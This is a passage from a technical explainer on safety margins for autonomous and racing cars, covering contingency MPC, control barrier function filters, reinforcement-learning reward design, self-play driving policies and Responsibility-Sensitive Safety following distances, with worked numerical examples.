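The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. That is tolerable in city traffic, but in a race it would lose the driver far more time than most safety margins do. Pek's dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), also reports that people in a driving simulator felt safer and more comfortable when an adaptive cruise control system used the method.

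### Two plans with the same first command

A fail-safe plan does not change the intended trajectory until the last moment. *Contingency MPC* prepares earlier by adjusting the car's path while the hazard is still only a possibility. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, describe a controller that repeats these steps:

1. It starts two plans from the car's present state. The nominal plan assumes the expected grip and follows the desired path. The contingency plan assumes ice, for example, and only has to keep the car stable and on the road.
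2. It optimises both plans together and requires them to have the same first command.
3. It applies that command and starts again.

The car can still follow either plan after the shared command, so the controller never has to choose between them. The contingency plan has no penalty for harsh steering or for leaving the desired path, because comfort matters little in an emergency.

The researchers tested the controller on a Volkswagen GTI in a left turn at 5 metres per second. They used friction coefficients of 0.25 for snow and 0.10 for ice, so the tightest possible turn had a radius of about 10 metres on snow and 25 on ice. On polished ice, an ordinary MPC controller followed the middle of the lane, slid off the road and regained grip only on the snow beyond. With contingency MPC, the car moved outwards before the bend and turned in early, which made its path less curved. It still left the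 road, but by only 20 centimetres.

Both controllers could only steer, and slowing down might have been the simplest way to avoid the problem. Contingency MPC also took longer to compute, averaging 11 milliseconds instead of 4.5. On the snow without ice, its detour was unnecessary.

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) describes a later experiment in which a two-tonne research car drove past parked cars at 12 metres per second. One parked car's door could swing up to a metre into the lane. The research car moved about 11 centimetres away before the door opened, then steered around it once it opened. The software was given the door's position, width and opening speed in advance.

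The size of this early shift depends on a weight P between 0 and 1, which engineers set according to how likely they think the event is. In a simplified problem, a point moves towards a hurdle N steps away that may rise by a height y. A worst-case controller moves up by y/N in the first step, while the contingency controller moves up by

yP / (P + N − 1)

With ten steps and P = 0.25, the contingency controller moves 0.027y and the worst-case controller moves 0.1y. In simulations where the hurdle had a 10 per cent chance of rising at each step, a weight of about 0.25 gave the lowest average cost.

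Alsterda and Gerdes stress that P affects only performance, because an avoidance manoeuvre exists whatever the value of P. That holds only if the contingency plan meets its constraints exactly. In both experiments the road limits were soft, and on the ice the car exceeded them. In the door case, the claim also depends on the door taking half a second to open fully, during which the car travels 6 metres. If an obstacle can appear instantly, the car has to stay clear of the whole area the obstacle could occupy from the start.

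The run to the wall shows how much time this approach can save over always assuming the worst. Suppose the road may be wet, which would halve the braking to 4 m/s². A car that always plans for a wet road takes 6.1 seconds instead of 5.0. But even on a wet road, the car can accelerate at 8 m/s² for the first 16.7 metres and still stop in time. If it then brakes fully for a tenth of a second and measures its deceleration, it can keep braking if the road is wet or accelerate again if the road is dry, in which case the run takes 5.04 seconds. The saving depends on a quick and reliable measurement.

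With several possible hazards, the controller needs more branches. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for planning around such hazards. It finds that engineers mostly handle faults in the car itself by detecting them and switching to a backup, but increasingly use branching plans for other road users, whose intentions stay uncertain. It also finds that methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for situations outside the software's experience rely mainly on testing.

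### Safety filters

A *safety filter* takes the command from any driver or controller and changes it only if it would leave the car without a safe continuation. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the car's state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the conditions that such a function must meet. In the simplest version, at every safe state there must be an available command for which

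dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the car may use up its reserve, h. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, so it can approach zero but not cross it.

Let u₀ be the proposed command, and suppose the car's state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f is the motion without any command and B the effect of the command u. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives in this form:

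minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to ∇h · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

If the proposed command satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the closest command that does.

For the wall, the natural choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left after full braking. The distance falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/b

and the condition becomes

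u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

On the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the only permitted command is full braking. Far from the wall, the bound is higher than full throttle, so the filter does nothing. The table shows the run to the wall with the filter on and the driver holding full throttle throughout. The second column gives the highest acceleration the filter allows at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from the wall.

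| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Hardest braking during the run (m/s²) | Time to within half a metre of the wall (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | −1.7 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Fastest plan, no filter | – | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The filter brakes early and gently when α is small, losing about a second, but brakes late and loses almost no time when α is large.

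Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that filters built from a precomputed safe set usually intervene only at its edge. Their method turns such a set into a barrier function, so engineers can use a single parameter to adjust how early the filter acts.

The barrier function also has to respect the brakes. Suppose engineers require a gap to the wall of at least one second of travel, or h = d − v. A car at 20 metres per second and 20 metres from the wall is then exactly on the edge of the supposedly safe set, but it would need to brake at 20 m/s² to stay there. Ames and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with an adaptive cruise control system, a common example of a safe following distance. Their first barrier function kept the required gap in simulation but braked harder than a typical comfort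 limit. They then derived barrier functions that include the limit on braking. *Reachability analysis* computes the largest possible safe set directly. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, use the equation

V(x) = min{ g(x), max V(x′) }

where g(x) is the present distance to failure, x′ is the next state and the maximum is over all available commands. V is therefore the smallest distance to failure that the car will reach if it does its best from now on. For the wall, g is the distance d, the best command is full braking, and V is d − v²/(2b), the barrier function from above. Few cases have such a simple formula, and the cost of solving the equation on a grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the car.

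Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate V. They used a racing simulator to test two filters based on the network with 83 people, most of whom had no racing experience. One took over completely when V reached zero, and the other used a barrier condition to adjust the driver's commands more smoothly. A third group drove without help.

| | Takes over at the limit | Adjusts smoothly |
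|---|---|---|
| Share of the session with intervention | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's command | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The smooth filter intervened more often, but drivers with it reported more control over the car. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The difference in safety between the two filters was not statistically significant. Lap time was not among the study's main measures, so the results do not show how much the smooth filter's frequent corrections slowed drivers down.

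### When the way out is not there

All these methods calculate a way out using assumed values for braking and grip. In the run to the wall, a car with brakes 5 per cent weaker than planned hits the wall at 4.5 m/s, and a backup manoeuvre that starts at the last moment fails in the same way. The barrier filter with α = 4 brakes slightly earlier, but the car still hits the wall at about 2.7 m/s. With α = 1, the filter never brakes harder than 5.8 m/s², so the weaker brakes would make no difference.

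Engineers can instead calculate h with a cautious value of b. Using 7.2 m/s² covers a 10 per cent loss of braking and adds about 0.14 seconds to the run, as the fixed margin did. But with 35 per cent less grip, as on the dust at Las Vegas, stopping from 20 metres per second would take 38 metres instead of 25.

In the ice test, Alsterda and colleagues found that some plans required more tyre force than was available, even though the controller had been prepared for ice. The controller approximated the tyre curve with a straight line, which quickly becomes inaccurate on a slippery surface.

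A filter's constraints may also rule out every command. Suppose one barrier function requires 90 per cent of the grip for cornering, to keep the car on the road, and another requires 60 per cent for braking, to avoid the car ahead. Each demand is feasible alone, but together they give a saturation ratio of 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, above the limit of 1. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where such conflicts can occur and whether a different α would resolve them. These tests apply to linear systems, but a car near its grip limit is strongly nonlinear.

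Even a safety filter that always finds a command can interfere with a fast controller. The fastest plan brakes along the edge of the safe set, where filters intervene. If the filter assumes slightly weaker brakes than the planner does, it overrides every late braking point, and the controller must then correct the resulting speed error. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the filter and planner the same limits.

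Control barrier functions can also trap a car. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how adding a filter to a controller that works well on its own can cause the system to settle at an unwanted point, circle endlessly or drift away. For example, if the controller aims straight through a parked car, the moving car may stop in front of it and stay there, because no small change to the command leads around it.

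*Autonomous Racing with Multiple Vehicles using a Parallelized Optimization with Safety Guarantee* (He, Zeng and Sreenath, 2021) describes such deadlocks as a common problem when racing controllers overtake without a separate planner. Their software plans a path through each possible gap in parallel, selects the best path and follows it with an MPC controller that includes barrier constraints. In simulation, the car overtook several moving vehicles without getting stuck.

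### Assuming the worst of other drivers

The area another vehicle could reach grows rapidly with time. If a planner has to avoid all of it for several seconds, it may reject every useful plan. Fail-safe planning reduces this problem because only the short first part of the intended trajectory and the emergency manoeuvre have to avoid that area.

Pek and Althoff also assume that other road users obey the law, so they guarantee only that the car will not cause a collision, and someone who breaks the rules could still hit it. Their prediction did not include right-of-way rules, however, and this caused 33 of the 54 false alarms in recorded traffic. In one case, the software treated an oncoming car that was waiting to turn left as if it might turn at any moment. Modelling the law in more detail would allow more plans but make the car more dependent on other people obeying it.

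In racing, a strict worst-case assumption about opponents would rule out driving side by side. An opponent one metre away that suddenly steers across at 8 m/s² makes contact after half a second, and a car with the track edge on its other side has no room to avoid it. Oh and colleagues did not treat opponents as adversaries when they trained their filter, because that would have made overtaking impossible. They accept that the filter cannot guarantee that it will prevent collisions. Drivers using the smooth filter collided less often than unassisted drivers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

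## Margins in driving policies learned by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in simulation. At each step the software, or *agent*, observes the car's state, chooses an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and in recent work this is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much future reward as possible. A *discount factor* slightly below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

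The agent also has to try actions that do not look best to discover better ones. This *exploration* affects how much margin the policy learns to keep.

### Walking along a cliff

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto demonstrate the effect with an example called cliff walking, which *Numerical Computing with Python* reproduces on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes the action it estimates to be best 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random, so beside the cliff it has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off at each move.

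Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods. Both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after action a in state s. When a step earns r and leads to state s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, so the risk of falling during exploration doesn't lower its estimates for cells beside the cliff. It learns the shortest path, 13 steps along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa's target includes the random exploratory steps, which lowers the estimates for cells beside the cliff. It learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward than Q-learning during training.

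By a rough calculation, the detour loses fewer points than the shortest path, which passes through ten cells directly above the cliff. A run along the shortest path averages about 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 falls, which lose 25 points, while walking one row higher adds only two steps. The shortest path becomes the better choice once the agent explores less than about 0.8 per cent of the time. If exploration gradually fades to nothing, both methods end up on the shortest path.

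A learned policy keeps a safety margin as large as the errors and penalties in its training made worthwhile. If the real car makes errors that never occurred in training, the policy leaves no margin for them.

### The rewards of a racing agent

GT Sophy, an agent from Sony AI, learned to race in the video game Gran Turismo Sport. In October 2021, four copies of it beat a team of four leading human players by 104 points to 52. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe the reward as a sum of terms with hand-tuned weights. These are the main ones:

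| Term | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, but none while off course |
| Off course | Penalty: time off course × speed² |
| Wall contact | Penalty: contact time × speed² |
| Passing | Metres gained or lost against nearby cars |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever is at fault |
| Hitting a car from behind | Penalty: squared difference in speed |

Progress grows in proportion to speed, but the off-course penalty grows with the square of speed. A tenth of a second off course at 200 km/h therefore incurs four times the penalty it would at 100 km/h, while the car covers only twice the distance.

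Fixed penalties are difficult to tune. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the agent either ignored a fixed wall penalty or braked to a standstill, depending on the penalty's size. Suppose an untrained policy hits a wall every 100 metres. If the penalty for each contact exceeds the reward for 100 metres of progress, standing still scores higher than driving, and training can settle there before the policy has learned to steer. Later agents scale their penalties. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) multiplies time off course by speed, and *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) combines a fixed collision penalty with one that grows with the squared difference in speed.

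An off-course penalty does not always slow a policy down. On the Maggiore track, GT Sophy lapped in 114.47 seconds with the penalty and 115.07 seconds without it. With the penalty, 98 per cent of its laps were clean, compared with 90 per cent without it.

Training noise also adds to GT Sophy's margin. GT Sophy's learning method, like Sarsa, calculates each target using a next action drawn from the policy, with the policy's random variation included. The software switches this variation off in evaluation runs, but the learned driving still leaves room for it.

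Choosing a penalty for collisions with other cars was harder. Wurman and colleagues first penalised the agent only when it was to blame, but race stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team then penalised every collision. On the fast Sarthe circuit, raising that penalty made the agent "very timid", so they added a separate penalty for collisions that stewards would probably consider unacceptable.

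The reward can also contain a large hidden penalty. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) give a one-eighth-scale car one point per metre of progress and subtract one point when it leaves the track, after which the simulator puts it back at a random place. At about 3 metres per second, with a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.05-second step, future progress is worth about 15 points. If training treats leaving the track as the end of the run, as is common, the car loses those points too, a hidden penalty about 15 times the stated one.

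### Randomised grip and delay

Engineers can deliberately build a margin into a policy by making the simulator less predictable. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator changes grip, mass or other properties at random between training runs.

Consider the wide arc through the 90-degree bend, which takes 3.69 seconds at full grip. Suppose the simulator multiplies the grip by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the policy cannot sense the result. If it leaves a share m of the average grip unused, its average time is

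3.69 / √(1 − m) + C × Pr(factor < 1 − m)

where C is the time lost by leaving the road. The table gives the value of m that minimises this time.

| Randomness of grip (σ) | Time lost by leaving the road (C) | Best margin (m) | Time added to the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 6 s | 5.7% | 0.11 s |
| 2% | 60 s | 7.1% | 0.14 s |
| 5% | 6 s | 12.4% | 0.25 s |
| 5% | 60 s | 16.3% | 0.34 s |

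Multiplying the penalty by 10 widens the margin by only a quarter to a third, whereas multiplying the randomness by 2.5 more than doubles it. With no randomness, even an enormous penalty produces no margin, because the simulated car never strays from its line.

Czechmanowski and colleagues measured this trade-off on their model car, on a track 17 metres long and one metre wide. They trained policies using randomisation with standard deviations of 0, 2, 5 and 10 per cent and drove 20 laps with each. As they randomised friction more, laps became slower and the car strayed less beyond the track edge. When they randomised every property of the car, the policies were both slower and less accurate than with friction alone. Their policy has no memory of earlier steps, so it cannot estimate the grip in the current run and has to drive cautiously in every run. The team chose to randomise only friction,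 with a standard deviation of 2 per cent.

A policy can learn to act early to compensate for a constant delay if the simulator includes that delay correctly. Wurman and colleagues retrained GT Sophy with its perception delayed by 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still lapped faster than the best humans. Czechmanowski and colleagues left the response time of the steering and motor out of the simulator. On the real car, the resulting policy steered too late, and its average lap took 6.79 seconds instead of 5.77. Neither test measures the effect of a delay that varies unpredictably.

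### Limits on average and rare losses

Engineers usually know better how many excursions they can accept than which penalty weight will produce that number. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets them set the limit directly, and the policy must maximise its reward while averaging at most d excursions per lap. The training software typically uses a Lagrange multiplier as the penalty weight, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The final multiplier is the rate at which reward, rather than lap time, would improve if the limit were loosened. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trains a racing policy with constraints taken from the car's dynamics.

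*Risk-sensitive* training gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose one line through a corner loses 60 seconds on 1 per cent of passes and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 0.6 seconds, while a safer line always loses 0.7 seconds. Ordinary training favours the first line because its average loss is lower. Risk-sensitive training can instead minimise the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of passes, known as the CVaR. This is 12 seconds for the first line and 0.7 for the second, so the policy takes the safer line, which is 0.1 seconds slower on average. GT Sophy's software estimates the spread of future rewards in 32 quantiles, but it trains the policy on their average.

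Sony's researchers applied their limits after training. They saved thousands of versions of GT Sophy and kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, time off course and collisions. Further races, a committee and test drivers then narrowed the choice.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, 2025) had a language model write the reward functions for agents in the game's successor. They ranked an agent last if it spent more time in collisions or off course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. When a person commented on the driving between rounds, all ten final agents stayed within these limits, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model gave the comments, only three of ten stayed within the limits.

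### From simulation to a real car

GT Sophy races in the same simulated physics it trained in, whereas a real car always differs from its simulator. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy to set the wheel speed and another to set how fast the wheel speed changes. Both did equally well in simulation, but on the real car the first often went more than 20 centimetres over the track edge and could not complete ten laps without a crash. The first policy gave abrupt commands that worked in simulation but not on the real car.

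The table compares the second policy with an MPC controller and a human expert over 20 real laps. The off-track error is the distance beyond the edge multiplied by the time spent there, so 0.002 metre-seconds corresponds to being 2 centimetres over the edge for a tenth of a second.

| Driver | Average lap (seconds) | Off-track error per lap (metre-seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.77 | 0.0022 |
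| MPC | 5.80 | 0.0008 |
| Human expert | 5.94 | 0.0197 |

The policy's fastest clean lap was 0.08 seconds quicker than the MPC controller's, but the difference between their average laps is too small to distinguish from chance. The policy's off-track error was 2.6 times as large as the controller's, so its advantage in speed may come partly from a smaller margin. A motion-capture system gave the car its exact position, so the test leaves out an important source of real-world error.

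Scale-car tests also show that the fastest lap is a poor guide to reliability. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026) compares policies from two simulators on a physical car. The policy with the faster best clean lap, 11.32 seconds against 12.16, was worse at completing repeated laps, though the comparison rests on nine runs. In *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a learned policy chose only how far ahead the steering should aim, with speed capped at 5 metres per second. The car completed all ten laps, averaging 11.13 seconds, though a policy that fails on one lap in four could still complete ten clean laps by chance. A controller with a fixed aiming distance could not finish repeated laps reliably.

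A slower policy is not necessarily safer. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two methods in which a policy learns corrections to a conventional controller. On tracks the policies had not seen before, the standard method took 58.03 seconds and had 0.22 collisions per lap. The improved method took 47.11 seconds and had no collisions.

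The learned policy with the closest link to a full-size race car comes from NTU Singapore. In *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026) recorded data from a real car at up to 256 kilometres per hour and used them to train a *world model*, a learned simulator of the car, its grip limits and its opponents. The policy then practised in this model. In simulated races, collisions fell from 41.9 to 5.8 per cent of interactions with other cars, while overtakes rose from 2.8 to 4.8 per lap. If each overtake counted as one interaction, about one lap in four would still include a collision.

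### Road policies trained by self-play

In *self-play*, one policy drives many or all of the vehicles in a simulation and learns from their encounters. Developers often randomize the reward weights for each vehicle and give them to the policy as an input. The same network then learns many driving styles, and engineers select one later by setting the reward weights.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives an agent 0.25 points for each waypoint and subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) for a collision at v metres per second, with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. A collision at 10 metres per second cancels the reward for eight waypoints if C = 1, but for less than one if C = 0.1, and the drive continues afterwards. The random weights fill the simulated roads with varied drivers, including reckless ones. For actual use, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) sets the collision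 weight to 3.0, the top of its training range. Engineers could not make that policy more cautious by raising this weight without going outside the training range.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) changed one weight at a time and tested the policy in 1,000 difficult traffic situations.

| Change to the normal setting | At-fault collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
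|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.95 |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 |
| No penalty for a short time to collision | 4.8% | 9.69 |
| No comfort penalty | 3.9% | 9.79 |
| Speed limit cut from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 |

Cutting the collision weight tenfold raised collisions by only a third, or 12 situations in 1,000, and some of that increase may be due to chance. One reason the increase was small is that the penalty also contains a term that grows with speed, so at 9 metres per second the total penalty fell only from 3.9 to 1.2.

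The *time to collision* is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In the normal setting, the policy loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second in which this time is below 3 seconds. One second below that threshold therefore cancels the one point for reaching the goal. This penalty applies before any contact occurs. Removing it raised collisions almost as much as cutting the collision weight did, and let the car drive 8 per cent faster.

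More caution eventually stops the car from making progress. At the most cautious setting, one simulated car waited at a junction for the whole test, although the human driver in the original recording had crossed at once. *CounterPlay* (2026) likewise finds that a cautious reward setting leads to fewer at-fault collisions but fewer completed drives. Its own policy scored almost as well at a setting halfway between normal and aggressive as at the aggressive one, with an at-fault collision rate of 1.79 per cent instead of 1.92.

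Self-play can also teach a margin that is sufficient only among copies of the same driver. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy with a simple reward. It caused collisions in 0.5 per cent of situations when copies of it drove the other cars, 4.0 per cent when the other cars followed a standard rule-based model, and 21.2 per cent when they replayed human driving and could not react to it. Wurman and colleagues had already met this problem with GT Sophy, because human players sometimes brake slightly earlier than it would, so they trained it against a mixture of its older versions and the game's built-in drivers.

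### Checks while the policy drives

A check at run time can add a margin that the policy did not learn. The simplest kind lowers the grip the car may use. During a real race, the NTU car spun after the safety-car phase ended, when it accelerated hard near the apex of a tight corner on tyres that were not warm enough. Shan and colleagues then tested a grip limit that drops when the tyres are cold and when the car's motion deviates from the world model's prediction. With both corrections, the rear of the car no longer broke away and the slip angle peaked at 1.4 degrees, but the car left the corner more slowly, and they do not report how much time it lost.

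The software also simulates 36 trajectories in the world model and discards those that end in a collision. With this step, the car overtook 23 per cent more often and collided less than without it. Here the check allowed faster driving, because the policy could attempt a pass and rely on the simulation to reject unsafe trajectories.

For road driving, Distelzweig and colleagues combined their self-play policy with a rule-based planner. The planner controls the car whenever one of its 15 proposals is safe and makes progress. Otherwise, the software simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and chooses the best. The results below come from the same difficult situations, with rule-based traffic.

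| Planner | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner alone | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Learned policy alone | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Both combined | 0.8% | 76.7% |

The combination caused a fifth as many collisions as the policy alone and reached slightly fewer goals. The trade-off was worse among very cautious cars, where the share of goals reached fell from 69.6 to 60.1 per cent and at-fault collisions fell only from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent.

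## Choosing margins for public roads

Travel time is only one consideration for a road car. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require them to drive at safe speeds, keep appropriate distances from others and avoid disrupting traffic, with the highest priority given to protecting human life. Passengers also want a smooth ride. For vehicles that carry standing passengers, the same rules normally cap horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of what tyres can provide on dry asphalt.

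On public roads, the largest uncertainty is what other drivers will do, which cannot be measured in advance the way a racing team measures its car's tracking error over many laps. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car with other vehicles on all sides. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a car that had to avoid such positions could not be driven at all.

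### Why weights need a hard margin

Planners often balance delay, discomfort and risk by giving each a weighted penalty. For example, a car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic might be able to pass now with 0.6 metres of clearance, or wait until it can leave 1.5 metres. The planner adds a penalty of 1 point per second of delay, and 10 × (1.5 − d)² points if the clearance d is below 1.5 metres.

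Passing now therefore carries a penalty of 8.1 points, so the car waits if the wait would last 5 seconds but squeezes past if it would last 10. Doubling the weight on clearance moves the tipping point to 16 seconds, but the car still squeezes past if the queue of oncoming cars is long enough. A hard constraint of at least 1.5 metres of clearance prevents the close pass however long the wait.

The same problem arises at stop lines, where a controller that only penalises crossing the line may plan to cross it. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second when a light turns red 30 metres ahead. It needs to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop at the line. If the controller minimises the square of the braking plus 0.5 times the square of the distance past the line, the car stops half a metre beyond it. If the weight on distance is raised from 0.5 to 5, the car still stops 5 centimetres over.

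A hard limit at the stop line can leave the car without a valid plan. If the traffic light changes when the car is 8 metres away, stopping in time would require braking at 10.6 m/s², more than most road tyres can deliver, so the planner needs a separate rule for such cases.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) provides such hard limits for driving among other cars. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The best-known part is the minimum gap to the car in front:

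d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2bᵣ) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The terms are as follows:

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car. In this time it covers vᵣρ, the first term.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time. It may be speeding up when the front car brakes, which adds the second term and raises its speed to vᵣ + aρ.
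- bᵣ is the braking that the rear car will at least apply after responding. The third term is its braking distance.
- b_f is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which the rear car can also use.

For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, bᵣ = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s², the gap is

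d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

or 2.6 seconds of travel. With cars 5 metres long, each one occupies 84 metres of road, so a lane carries about 1,280 vehicles an hour. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gap (metres) | Gap (seconds) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| Response time 1 second | 103 | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| Instant response | 56 | 1.9 | 1,760 |
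| No acceleration while responding | 71 | 2.4 | 1,420 |
| Own braking 6 m/s² | 39 | 1.3 | 2,450 |
| Own braking 8 m/s² | 19 | 0.6 | 4,490 |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 60 | 2.0 | 1,650 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 90 | 3.0 | 1,130 |
| Front car stops instantly | 135 | 4.5 | 770 |

Most of the gap comes from the difference between the two braking rates. Even a car whose computer reacted instantly would need 56 metres, while a car that brakes as hard as the one in front needs only 19. The rear car cannot predict how hard the front car will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

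### Human following distances

Human drivers keep smaller gaps. *Quantum Annealing for Realistic Traffic Flow Optimization* (2025) gives 1.5 to 2.5 seconds as the usual range of desired gaps in car-following models and cites the common two-second rule. The US *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard reference for road engineers, puts the capacity of a good motorway lane at about 2,400 cars an hour. At that rate, one car passes every 1.5 seconds, with a gap of about 1.3 seconds between bumpers.

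At 30 metres per second, a gap of 1.3 seconds is about 40 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to brake at 8.8 m/s² to avoid hitting a car ahead that braked at 8 m/s². People can drive this way mainly because the car ahead seldom brakes so hard without warning. They also see brake lights further ahead, which the formula does not include.

The RSS gap in seconds also grows with speed. Under the same assumptions, a lane carries the most traffic, 1,890 vehicles an hour, at about 33 km/h. Shorter gaps at high speed would require the cars to brake harder or to know more about the cars in front.

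### From a distance to a driving rule

RSS also prescribes a *proper response*. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has the response time to react and must then brake at bᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car uses the fact that the gap was still sufficient just before it became too small, so the braking assumed in the formula is enough. Once the gap is safe again, or the car has stopped, the same argument applies to the next time the gap becomes too small.

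With several cars nearby, the software calculates the highest acceleration each one permits and uses the lowest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate away from someone approaching from behind, that requirement could conflict with braking for the car in front.

When two cars approach each other on a narrow road, both have to brake. If each drives at 10 metres per second, and the car on its correct side brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need 46 metres between them. Four further rules cover reckless cut-ins, right of way, poor visibility and accidents that a car can avoid without causing another. For example, a car may not take the right of way unless others give it.

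The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules, but it analyses driving in the same direction and in opposite directions separately and assumes that a car stops before switching between forward and reverse. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the model as a way to break safety into conditions that engineers can check, and discusses what a complete safety proof would still need.

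*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises how the model can assign responsibility. A driver may depart from the proper response to help someone else, for instance by braking less to leave room for the car behind, but under the rule alone that driver has acted wrongly.

### Adjusting the distance to the conditions

*VLM-CASE* (2026) replaces the fixed value for the car's own braking with μg, the maximum deceleration that road friction allows, capped at the limit of the brakes. In the example at 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road needs a following distance of 19 metres. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it needs 57 metres if the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², but only 21 metres if the wet road limits both cars equally. A car therefore needs the extra distance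 mainly when its tyres are worse than those of the car ahead or when the car ahead may be on a drier patch.

The method also adds distance when the sensors see poorly:

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here o measures visibility from 0 to 1, v is the speed, and engineers choose d₀, τ and α. With d₀ = 5 metres, τ = 1 second and α = 0.5, a car at 30 metres per second adds 17.5 metres when visibility falls to 0.75. Since α is at most 1, even a slight loss of visibility can add a lot of distance.

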